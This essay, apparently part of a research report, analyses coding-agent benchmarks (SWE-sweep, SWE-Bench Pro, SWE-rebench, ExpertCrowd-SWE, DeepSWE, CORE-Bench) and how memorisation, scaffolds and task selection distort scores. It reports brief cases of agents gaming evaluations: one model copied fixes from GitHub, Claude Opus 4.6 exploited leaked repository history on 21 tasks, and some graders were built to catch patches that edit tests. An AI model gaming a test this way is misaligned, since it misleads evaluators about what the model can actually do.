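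The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests newer models. Its tasks are larger, and its grading criteria build on ones that open-source maintainers wrote to judge whether code is fit to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are weighted marks, not acceptance rates, and a patch that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Even so, the generation of models that solves nearly all of Pro is still some way from satisfying a demanding maintainer.

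### Taking the issue away

Withholding the issue is the most direct way to find out how much it contributes. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a whole repository and told them to fix every bug they could find, with no hint of what or where the bugs were.

The team, most of them at Meta, started from bugs that 100 projects had already fixed. To estimate roughly when each bug was introduced, they looked up the last edit to the lines that its fix later changed. For each project, they then picked the version that had the most of these bugs at once, and confirmed that each bug's tests failed on that version and passed with the fix. This gave them 4,068 bugs. The agents had no internet access and no record of the project's later history.

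It would be unfair to mark an agent down for missing a bug that nobody could recognise from the code, so three language models judged every candidate. The team kept a bug only if all three agreed that the repository showed what the correct behaviour should be, for instance in its documentation or existing tests. Four of the researchers checked a random sample of 50, and at least three of them agreed with the models on 49. One bug that met the standard was in SciPy, a library for scientific computing. A function was supposed to check two lists of numbers, `x` and `y`, for missing values, but because of a typo it checked `x` twice.

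The best of the seven models in the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs at an average cost of $72 per repository. GPT-6 Astra, which joined the public leaderboard in October, fixed 9.5% for $32.50 per repository, according to 杨 (2026) in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The scoring is strict, because an agent gets no credit for a repository if its changes break any test that used to pass.

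Lieret and colleagues also varied how much the agents knew, using 20 of the repositories, which had 684 bugs in total. Luna is a smaller and much cheaper model than Sol.

| What the agent received, besides the code | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Exact lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
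| The bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| The bug reports and exact lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| The bug reports and exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

With the bug reports, Sol fixed nearly sixteen times as many bugs as it did without them, on the same code and tests. The low score without the reports can't be explained by unfair tests or by fixes that clashed with one another, because either problem would have kept Sol from fixing three-quarters of the bugs in one go when it had the reports.

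Part of the jump may be memory. The fixes are public, so the models have probably trained on later versions of these projects in which the bugs are gone. That training helped them little when they had only the old code to look at, but a bug report might help them recall a partly memorized fix. The experiment can't separate this recall from ordinary understanding of the report.

### A large search or a shortage of ideas?

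The low score of 4.7% could come from the size of the search rather than from models being unable to think of a fix unless someone tells them what to do. A repository may have hundreds of thousands of lines, and the typical fix changes seven of them. Sol fixed 13.4% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines of code and only 1.2% in those with more than 500,000. The hints in the table also raised Sol's score, though none of them included anything about what was wrong. Naming the files roughly doubled the score, giving the lines nearly doubled it again, and using a separate run for each bug nearly doubled it once more.

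The low score may also leave out useful work. Lieret and colleagues used language models to count the bugs each agent had tried to fix, listed or not. They counted around 4,000 attempts by Sol, of which only about 190 fixed a listed bug. The rest may include genuine bugs that no user reported, along with many false alarms, but nobody has checked. Claude Opus 5 attempted only about 390 fixes, and about one in seven fixed a listed bug.

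Even so, the size of the search can't fully explain why the agents missed bugs. They could take up to 1,000 steps and 12 hours on each repository, but the longest run stopped after 648 steps and 5.5 hours, and every run ended because the agent declared itself finished. The agents also sometimes missed bugs in files they had opened. Of the files that needed a fix, Sol had opened 18.5% after 140 actions but had dealt with all the listed bugs in only 1.7%.

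The most useful comparison is between the two rows of the table in which the agent got the exact lines and a separate run for each bug, which left it hardly anything to search. Sol fixed 39.2% of the bugs when it had to work out what was wrong with those lines, and 87.3% when it also had the report. The tests explain little of that gap. In a stricter check, Lieret and colleagues found that at most 12.4% of the bugs had tests with requirements that the repository might not fully support.

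In these cases, the models lack the ability to notice that code doesn't do what it should. A careful reviewer has that ability, and it matters in research, where an error in an experiment can go unnoticed for weeks. But it doesn't take a new idea to see, for example, that a function has checked `x` twice. SWE-sweep is closer to research than issue-fixing is in one respect, because the agent has to find its own problems. The agent still knows, though, that there are bugs to find and that the repository contains the standard for recognising them. A researcher looking for a better way to train a model can't assume that one exists or that there is already a standard for recognising it.

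## Do private code and recent issues give a better measure?

A milder reform than removing the bug report is to keep the task the same but use issues that a model can't have seen in training, either because the code is private or because people reported the issues after training ended. Scores usually fall when researchers do this, but the size of the fall is a poor estimate of how much memory contributed to the original score.

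### The three sets of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to make memorisation harder. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, divided into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Tasks private |
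| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Tasks private, scores published |

The team left out very small fixes, so the average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two lines changed.

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. But the code is still on the web, and OpenAI later ran probes and found mild contamination on Pro.

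The held-out set has the same weakness. Its list of tasks is secret, but the projects and their fixes are public, so a model may have trained on them. The set is better at detecting whether a developer has overfitted a model by tuning it to the 731 public tasks. A much higher score on the public set than on the held-out one would suggest this. However, according to Scale Labs' official results page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, held-out scores will not appear on the public leaderboards. Snorkel AI similarly keeps 50 of Senior SWE-Bench's 100 tasks private, although all 100 come from open-source projects.

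Only the commercial set keeps the code itself out of reach.

### The same models on public and private code

The table shows eight models that Scale AI tested on both the public and commercial sets. The first four pairs of scores come from Deng and colleagues. The other four come from Morph's September 2026 copy of Scale AI's leaderboards. Morph sells tools for coding agents.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Fall in points |
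|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Every model did worse on private code. The commercial set is small, and the newer models' scores on it have a margin of error of about six points. Opus 4.6's drop could be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's almost certainly isn't.

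Comparing runs with different limits can greatly exaggerate the drop in scores from public to private code. Scale AI originally limited each attempt to $2 and 50 turns, then reran the models on the public set with 250 turns and no spending limit. Sonnet 4's public score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. Morph's table lists the 42.7% next to a commercial score of 9.1%, which seems to come from the earlier, limited runs, since Scale Labs pairs Opus 4.1's limited public score with its commercial one. If so, the different limits account for about 25 points of Sonnet 4's apparent 34-point drop, roughly three times as much as the move to private code.

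### What else could cause the fall

Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of navigating business software, and they may be right. Scores within the public set already vary widely by project. Every model fails more than 90% of the tasks in some projects, while the best models solve over half in others. The eighteen commercial codebases could easily be harder on average, which would lower scores even if no model had memorised anything.

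The mix of programming languages also affects the average score, since the models generally did better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript. Private code may have worse documentation, because a startup's engineers can ask a colleague, while open-source maintainers have to explain their code to potential contributors they don't know.

The task descriptions and tests could have an even larger effect. When Deng and colleagues gave models only the problem statement on the public set, without the list of requirements and the interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Each drop is larger than the same model's drop in the table, and memory did not cause it. If the commercial tasks had slightly vaguer requirements or stricter tests, that could produce much of the gap.

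Some of the fall may also occur because agents can look up public fixes online but not a startup's private ones. Models differ greatly in how often they do this. One leading model copied hundreds of fixes from GitHub, but Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites on only 32 of 642 tasks when Dan and colleagues left the network open. A model that often looks up fixes would lose more on private code than one that doesn't, even if both had memorised the same amount.

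Comparing how far two models' scores fall avoids some of these problems, because both models face the same two sets of tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell 11 points more than Opus 4.6's, and Scale AI ran both with the same scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 gained more from the code being public. But the 11-point difference is barely outside the combined margin of error, and GPT-5.4 might be weaker in the languages the startups use.

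For a company choosing a model to work on its own code, the cause hardly matters, and the commercial score is probably the better guide.

### Benchmarks built from company code

Other companies have made private benchmarks for this practical purpose. Databricks (2026), a data and software company, tests coding agents on its own codebase of several million lines to decide which ones give its engineers the best results for the money.

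Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from several businesses. Its tasks include billing, tax calculation and customer migration, and often involve more than one service. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. The same model solved 99.1% of the repaired public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so this looks like a drop of about 60 points.

Memory can't plausibly explain a difference that large, since the experiments on Verified estimated its effect at roughly 5 to 10 points. The Real-SWE tasks must be harder, less clearly specified or more strictly graded. The benchmark also has only ten tasks. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and scaffold and scored 640 runs, or eight attempts per task for each combination. Repeating a task shows how reliably an agent solves it, but 80 attempts at ten tasks are much weaker evidence about company code in general than single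 attempts at 80 tasks would be.

### Issues newer than the model

Benchmarks that use new public issues don't need private code. A team at the cloud company Nebius runs SWE-rebench, which automatically collects new issues from active open-source projects. The team marks a model's result as possibly contaminated if any of the issues were created before the model's release. It runs every model five times with the same simple scaffold and instructions.

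Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in the January 2026 round, AI-Radar (2026) reported. In the February round, which had 57 tasks, it led with 65.3%, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. GPT-5.2 at medium effort followed with 64.4%, and the open-weight model GLM-5 with 62.8%. Stronger models have since replaced most of these models.

Opus 4.6 scored 15 points lower on fresh issues than the 80.8% it had scored on Verified. Its score on fresh issues also changed by almost 14 points between January and February, and GLM-5's rose from 42.1% to 62.8%. The tasks differed between the two months, and AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* notes that the organisers had also dropped a limit of 80 steps per attempt. Neither model had become less dependent on memory in that time. Changes like these can shift scores by more than the whole estimated effect of memory on Verified.

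AI Productivity also points out that the top six models were within 1.3 points of one another on Verified but spread over nearly six points on SWE-rebench, and treats this as a clue to how some models got their scores. The clue is weak, because six points on 57 tasks is three or four tasks, and harder tests tend to spread out models that are bunched near the top of an easier one. The Nebius team warns that SWE-rebench scores may be lower than Verified scores because its automatic collection lets in some issues that are badly described or impossible to solve.

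Larger rounds reduce the noise. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a later update with 110 new Python tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. After that update, the organisers planned to release bigger batches less often.

SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, uses the same approach on a larger scale. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) object in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that the original SWE-bench never changes, covers only 12 projects and takes a lot of manual work to build. Their replacement automatically collects issues and sets up each project's software. By June 2025, SWE-bench-Live (2025) had 1,565 tasks, all created since the start of 2024, from 164 projects. With so many projects, the average depends less on a handful of them. But the smaller "Lite" set on its leaderboard covered issues from January 2024 to April 2025, which are now older than any leading model.

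### How to isolate memory

A better experiment would compare two models as well as two groups of issues. The older and newer issues would come from the same projects, with fixes of similar size and similar estimates of how long a developer would need. The *exposed* model would have been trained after the older fixes became public but before the newer ones did. The *unexposed* model would have been trained before either group appeared.

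Suppose the exposed model solves 70% of the older issues and 58% of the newer ones, a fall of 12 points. The unexposed model solves 50% and 45%, a fall of 5. The unexposed model couldn't have memorised either group, so its 5-point fall reflects the newer issues being harder. Subtracting it leaves 7 points as the estimated effect of memory on the exposed model's score. In general, if *E* and *U* are the scores of the exposed and unexposed models,

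memory effect = (*E*<sub>older</sub> − *E*<sub>newer</sub>) − (*U*<sub>older</sub> − *U*<sub>newer</sub>).

These figures are invented. A real version would need to give both models the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts. The organisers would also have to check both groups' tests to the same standard, block the internet and remove any later history from the copy of the project that the agent receives. Morph cites a report by a user of one popular scaffold that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and exploited such history on 21 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

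The calculation also assumes that harder issues lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That is doubtful if one model is much stronger, as the model trained later usually is. Matching the two groups of issues closely for difficulty reduces the problem, because it leaves a smaller difference in difficulty to correct for. It would be better to train the same model twice, once with the older fixes and the discussions around them in the data and once without, but few people outside AI companies could do this with a large model.

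SWE-rebench already has dated issues and a fixed scaffold, so it could support the version with two models. Chen and colleagues came close to this design when they used recent SWE-rebench issues as a control for their disguised repositories, but they had no unexposed model for comparison.

### The price of secrecy and freshness

Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed two-thirds of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, and users have found further faults. One user reported that in a task from Navidrome, a music server, the written instructions were to return no value but the test required one, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Other users found that one way of running the benchmark counted a task as failed if its tests took longer than 60 seconds. The commercial set may have fewer such faults or more, but only Scale AI and the people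 it works with can check.

Private tasks also become less private with use. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the developer the code and the issue. Even if the developer never trains on them, it can use repeated scores to choose the version of a model that does best on that set. Deng and colleagues restricted their detailed analysis to the public tasks because they were concerned about leaks.

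Recent issues don't have to be kept secret, but the organisers have to keep replacing them, because an issue that is new to today's models will be in the training data of later ones. Chen and colleagues add that such collections are small and cover only some kinds of issue. The constant replacement also makes progress harder for forecasters to measure. If the score rises from one batch to the next, either the models have improved or the issues have become easier. To tell which, the organisers have to run some of the old models on each new batch.

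### Still a stated fault

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) criticised the benchmark for concentrating on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. The private code in SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set is unfamiliar to models, and the larger changes it requires make the tasks somewhat less simple. A model that solves half of this set has shown that it can learn a codebase it has never seen and make substantial changes to it. This is useful evidence about AI research, because much of the code inside an AI company is also private.

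In tasks drawn from private code or recent issues, someone has still told the model what to fix or add, and other engineers have already shown that it can be done. A startup's billing system may have its own rules, but a programmer can usually repair it with the same conditions, database queries and checks that repair other billing systems. A model that passes such a task is very unlikely to have recalled the fix, but the pass doesn't show whether it combined familiar methods or derived something new.

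## Do tasks written for the test demand more originality?

Benchmark makers can pay engineers to write new tasks instead of collecting old issues. Nobody has published fixes for these tasks, so a model can't have memorised them or look them up. A benchmark built from old issues also reuses tests that a project's maintainers wrote to confirm one particular patch, whereas engineers who write a new task write its grader from the task's specification. Both changes make the score more trustworthy, but they don't by themselves make the tasks demand more original thinking, which depends on what the engineers ask for.

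### Writing a ticket

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks written by engineers from Toptal, a company that hires out freelance experts. Each engineer picks a software project they know well, nearly always an open-source one, and writes a ticket for a change that its team might want. They may not use a bug already fixed in public, and they must write a working solution and keep it unpublished. The agent works offline on a copy of the project with no later history, and 76 of the 100 tasks are private.

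The tickets specify what the change should achieve but not how to achieve it. The median ticket is 148 words long, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines. In SWE-Bench Pro, which gives much more detailed instructions, the average reference solution changes 107 lines.

Vrdoljak and colleagues told the task writers which kinds of difficulty were allowed. The agent may have to connect several parts of the program, or make something faster without giving up a property required by the ticket. It may also have to follow unwritten conventions that can be inferred from the code, or deal with the consequences of an early design choice. Tasks may not depend on facts that appear nowhere in the repository. That rule would have excluded the scikit-learn task in SWE-bench whose tests required the exact wording of a warning that the model was never given.

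The team also tested the graders. Every grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the untouched code zero. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a second, different solution, but the other 65 tasks had no such check. For 30 tasks, it had to reject a cheating patch, such as one that edited the tests. The team lists an independent audit of the graders as future work. The paper reports no scores for human engineers, so it's unclear how well a second expert would do with the same 148 words.

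### How a run gets its mark

A task's grader has a list of criteria, ten in the median task, with weights that add up to 1. The author can mark some criteria as *blockers*, meaning that a change that fails one is missing something essential. Some tasks also have *gates*, conditions that a maintainer would never trade for anything else, such as leaving the project's existing tests alone. If criterion *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and the run scores *c<sub>i</sub>* on it, between 0 and 1, the rule is:

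- if any gate fails, the score is 0;
- if the gates hold but a blocker fails, the score is Σ*w<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>* or the task's cap, whichever is lower;
- otherwise the score is Σ*w<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose a ticket asks for a way to cancel a batch of jobs in a queue, and the cap is 0.60. (The task is invented, but Vrdoljak and colleagues give 0.60 as an example of a cap.)

| Criterion | Weight | Result |
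|---|---|---|
| Waiting jobs in the batch never start | 0.35 | Pass |
| Running jobs finish and save their results (blocker) | 0.25 | Fail |
| The batch is listed as cancelled | 0.25 | Pass |
| Cancelling the same batch twice does no harm | 0.15 | Pass |

The passed criteria add up to 0.75, but the failed blocker brings the score down to 0.60. If the agent had failed only the last criterion, it would have scored 0.85. If it had edited the project's own tests and the task had a gate against that, it would have scored 0.

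Gates can lower a score drastically. On a real task about cancellation in the job-queue library Asynq, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five runs, while the generally weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Across the whole benchmark, though, caps and gates lowered the score of only about one run in ten. Without them, Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points more, and the ranking would have been the same.

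### Two-thirds of the marks, a quarter of the tasks

Seven models attempted each task five times in October 2026.

| Model | Score | Runs with full marks | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
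| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The 67.3% is an average of partial marks, not the share of tasks that Opus 5.5 solved. Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its runs, which is the closest figure to an ordinary pass rate. Fable 5.1, which solved 99.1% of the repaired tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, earned full marks on 8.6% of its runs here.

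Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is not statistically significant, and the rule for repeating runs may have helped Opus 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output, which happened to 27 of Opus 5.5's runs and none of Astra's. Counting those 27 as zeros would have lowered Opus 5.5's score by around three points, which is most of its lead.

The pattern of failures is better evidence about originality than the averages are. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but in every run on only nine of them. Counting only its best run on each task would raise its score to 80.9%. A model that gets everything right in one run can come up with the ideas the task requires, so its other runs probably failed because it overlooked something.

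The models also tend to fail on different tasks. Opus 5.5 and Astra differed by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 tasks. Senior SWE-Bench, which also gives short, informal instructions, had a similar result in its July update (Snorkel AI, 2026). Three leading models each solved 33 tasks to the benchmark's standard, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one.

If these tasks needed an idea that no current model could come up with, the models would probably all fail them. That happens on a few tasks. For one ExpertCrowd-SWE ticket, the agent had to add a way to export designs from a compiler called CirC to SystemVerilog, a language for describing computer chips. All seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task may need an unusual idea, but the scores could equally be this close because the ticket or the grader is faulty, or because the job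 is so big that every agent finished only the same small part.

### DeepSWE and FrontierSWE

The benchmark most similar to ExpertCrowd-SWE is DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects, whose maintainers never received the solutions. Hand-written programs check how the finished software behaves, and each attempt either passes or fails.

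Vrdoljak and colleagues criticise DeepSWE because the best models score so close together on it. In early October, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 71.4% and 72.3%, a gap of 0.9 points, or one task out of 113. On ExpertCrowd-SWE the same four models are 34.8 points apart, and DeepSeek drops from third place to sixth.

Those DeepSWE figures come from Mercor's copy of the leaderboard. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that tracks published scores, lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% on Datacurve's own leaderboard in September, and InfoQ (2026) attributes the same number to OpenAI. So the gap between Astra's scores on the two leaderboards is larger than the spread among the four models on either one. Newer models have scored a little higher in their developers' own tests, with 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder Full and 77.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

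Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page lists the benchmark as not saturated, which is fair, since the best models still fail more than a fifth of the time. But neither DeepSWE nor ExpertCrowd-SWE can rank models that are a point or two apart. ExpertCrowd-SWE's margins of error run from 3.3 to 5.5 points, almost entirely because of which 100 tasks happen to be in the set.

FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, has far larger tasks. In its first version, agents ran for an average of 11 hours per task and failed nearly all of them, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. The September 2026 version has 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit, and gives partial credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page mentions a task to rewrite git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. Other tasks are to decode speech from magnetic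 recordings of the brain and to train a weather-forecasting model. These last two are much closer to research than anything in DeepSWE, though an agent could start from published work on both.

### SWE Atlas and the gold patches

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* was only partly written from scratch. Engineers wrote new instructions and marking criteria for its 284 tasks, but the reference solutions for its 70 refactoring tasks (reorganising code without changing what it does) come from pull requests that real projects had merged. In the other tasks, models write tests or answer questions about how a program behaves. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 led with 43.5% overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 41.9%. The top score on the questions alone has since reached 52.7% on Mercor's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard.

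Since the refactoring solutions are public, Scale AI checked whether models were copying them. For each passing patch, it divided the number of added lines shared with the gold patch by the number of distinct added lines in the two patches combined. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Scale AI takes this to mean that a third to a half of the added lines matched, which understates the overlap. If two patches each add 100 distinct lines, a ratio of 0.51 means they share about 68 of them, and 0.35 means they share about 52.

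Much of this overlap can be explained without copying. Refactoring moves existing code around, so any two correct solutions will contain many of the same lines, and most of the tasks also specify the new code's interface. On the test-writing tasks, where the agent has more freedom, the average overlap was only 0.08 to 0.11. A model that regularly pasted in the published answer would have scored close to 1. The average could still hide a few copies, though, and a model might remember how the maintainers divided up the code and write its own version. Measuring how much two different models' solutions overlap with each other would be a good control.

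*SWE Atlas* is more useful for measuring whether a model can design a check that could fail, a part of research that issue-fixing mostly leaves out. To grade the test-writing tasks, Scale AI runs the agent's tests on the working program, then again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Good tests pass the first time and fail the second. In one task, the stub for a function that processes email simply returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested a case where 0 was the right answer, so its tests passed whether or not the function worked. A researcher who makes this mistake runs an experiment that would appear to confirm the hypothesis whatever happened. Avoiding it takes care and some imagination about what could go wrong, but it doesn't require a new method.

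### Keeping the tasks that models fail

After the engineers wrote their tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 because they were difficult for current models. Choosing tasks this way keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it necessarily lowers the scores.

Scores on an early version of Cognition's FrontierCode depended heavily on which tasks were counted. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing FrontierCode* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply scores of roughly 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. Cognition led with 13.4%, but it could have published any of these numbers as the same model's score on the same kind of work.

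Opus 5.5's 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE would have been higher if the team had kept the easier tasks, and nobody outside the team can say how much higher. The score therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 can do two-thirds of a senior engineer's job. Task selection also affects any comparison between benchmarks. Part of the difference between Fable 5.1's scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE and on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro comes from how the team chose the tasks, and part comes from the change from pass-or-fail marking to partial marks.

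Selection also makes a benchmark's difficulty depend on the models available when it was built. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on FrontierCode, but The Decoder reported 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, which came out soon afterwards. If the makers of a benchmark kept tasks because a model had failed them once or twice, some improvement of this kind is an illusion. A few of those failures would have been bad luck, and the same model would have done better on a second try.

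Selecting tasks doesn't bias a comparison between models on the same fixed tasks, as long as the makers didn't choose tasks because one of those models failed them. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, each task writer ran their task five times on Claude Opus 5 while building it. If those runs influenced which tasks were selected, the benchmark is slightly unfair to Anthropic's models, which may share Opus 5's weaknesses, though Opus 5.5 still came first.

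The companies behind these suites have something to gain from the results. Toptal hires out the kind of expert who wrote ExpertCrowd-SWE, and Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, so both benefit when a benchmark shows that models still struggle with expert-written tasks. Cognition has a more direct interest because it trains its own coding models. One of them, announced in *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), scored 42.3% on a later version of FrontierCode, just behind GPT-5.5's 43.0%. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but all of FrontierCode's tasks and three-quarters of ExpertCrowd-SWE's are private, so buyers and forecasters have to take much about the results on trust.

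### New tasks, old methods

Hard tasks can be ordinary. One FrontierCode task is to write a small helper function for printing warnings and use it wherever the project prints one. Opus 4.8 kept failing because, when a warning ran over several lines, it used the helper for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper in case somebody later changed where warnings are sent. That is a reasonable requirement, and learning to write code this way would make a model a better engineer without making it more inventive.

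The tickets in ExpertCrowd-SWE are bigger, but they too can be new without requiring a new method. One task is to add a check to SQLAlchemy, a library that connects Python programs to databases. The check runs before a database gets a new foreign key, a rule that every entry in one table must match an entry in another. No published patch does exactly this, but database administrators have long known how to search for entries that would violate such a rule. The work is in fitting that search into SQLAlchemy without disturbing anything else. FrontierSWE's git task is much longer, but it also has a thoroughly documented answer, since git's source code is public in another programming language.

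This is interpolation, and the rules for writing tasks favour it. Connecting modules, balancing speed against safety and learning a project's conventions all require reasoning about a particular codebase, but an agent can do them with techniques it already knows. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that their repositories are public and probably in the training data, so familiarity with a project can still help, as it did on SWE-bench Verified.

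Most AI research is interpolation too, and an agent that turns 148 words into 471 working lines of code is interpolating on a useful scale. Authored tasks are therefore better evidence than mined ones about the implementation stage of research, where a researcher usually describes an idea in a paragraph and leaves the details to whoever writes the code. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, whose tasks were picked for being hard, the best models get most of such a job right and finish all of it about a quarter of the time.

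Tasks written for the test could in principle measure whether a model can derive something new, but their writers would have to supply discoveries of their own. ExpertCrowd-SWE's reviewers reject any proposed task that its author hasn't already solved, because without a working solution they can't tell whether the task is possible or the grader is fair. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices would otherwise make an excellent task. The ticket would take one sentence, and the grader would only have to check the product and count the multiplications. But the task would have required a new idea only before Strassen published the method in 1969, and until then only he could have supplied the reference solution.

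## What does replicating published research test?

Published papers are a large supply of existing discoveries, each with results to check an answer against. A *replication suite* is a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce those results. The agent has to run experiments and interpret the numbers, which are stages of research that issue-fixing mostly leaves out. It has less to do in suites that supply the authors' working code than in those that supply only the paper.

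### Running the authors' code

CORE-Bench (2024) gives the agent the most help. Its tasks come from papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences whose code the benchmark's makers had already run successfully. In the hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no other instructions. It must get the software working and answer questions about the output, such as which group in a study had the highest median on a heart measurement. A program compares the answers with the makers' own results, allowing for some variation between runs.

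By early 2026 the best agents had almost reached the maximum score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' logs to find out what the high scores meant. They used language models to flag suspicious successes and failures, then checked the flagged cases by hand. Of the 45 tasks, 15 contained errors, and 20 had a shortcut that let an agent answer without reproducing the paper. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 had at least one.

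Seven of the 15 errors were in the grading, which could reject a correct answer because the agent had rounded it differently. Four tasks were impossible, for example because a dataset was no longer online. Another task asked for the highest value on a graph's axis, but its answer key gave the lowest. The shortcuts were often trivial. For example, an agent could guess the label of the blue line in a plot because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Earlier agents had rarely encountered these faults because they tended to get stuck installing old software.

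Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with the CORE-Agent scaffold, and several versions of GPT-5 missed only one task with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI. So the high scores had not depended on the faults in the original tasks.

The scores depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with Codex CLI but only 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 scored lower with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, than with CORE-Agent, falling to 92.3%. But the time limits also differed, with 45 minutes per task for Claude Code and five hours for CORE-Agent. On one task, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right number when its 45 minutes ran out.

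Agents also scored highly in other fields. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, 12 configurations of Codex CLI scored between 84% and 100%. These scores may be slightly too high, because the team dropped five tasks after studying the ones that those same configurations had failed. But even scores 10 points lower would support the conclusion that current agents can nearly always run a paper's code if it is known to run.

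### A trial with people

Nadgir and colleagues then ran a small randomised trial to measure how much an agent helps a person do this work. The trial used one chosen result from each of 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. Five of the researchers each tried to reproduce ten of these results, five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and five without any generative AI. At least one person attempted each result with the agent and at least one attempted it without. Each session had a three-hour limit.

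Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, after adjusting for differences between papers and between people. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The real time saving may be larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the time limit and none of the aided ones did. In 19 of the 25 aided sessions, the agent did everything once a person started it.

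The five participants also wrote the study and knew when they had an agent, so they may have worked faster with it because they expected to. The papers were convenient to replicate, with public code and data and less than about 45 minutes of computing. The trial measured time, not accuracy, although at least one attempt matched the published result for 18 of the 20 papers. Bias could explain part of the twofold difference, but only a large bias could explain all of it.

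### Working from the paper alone

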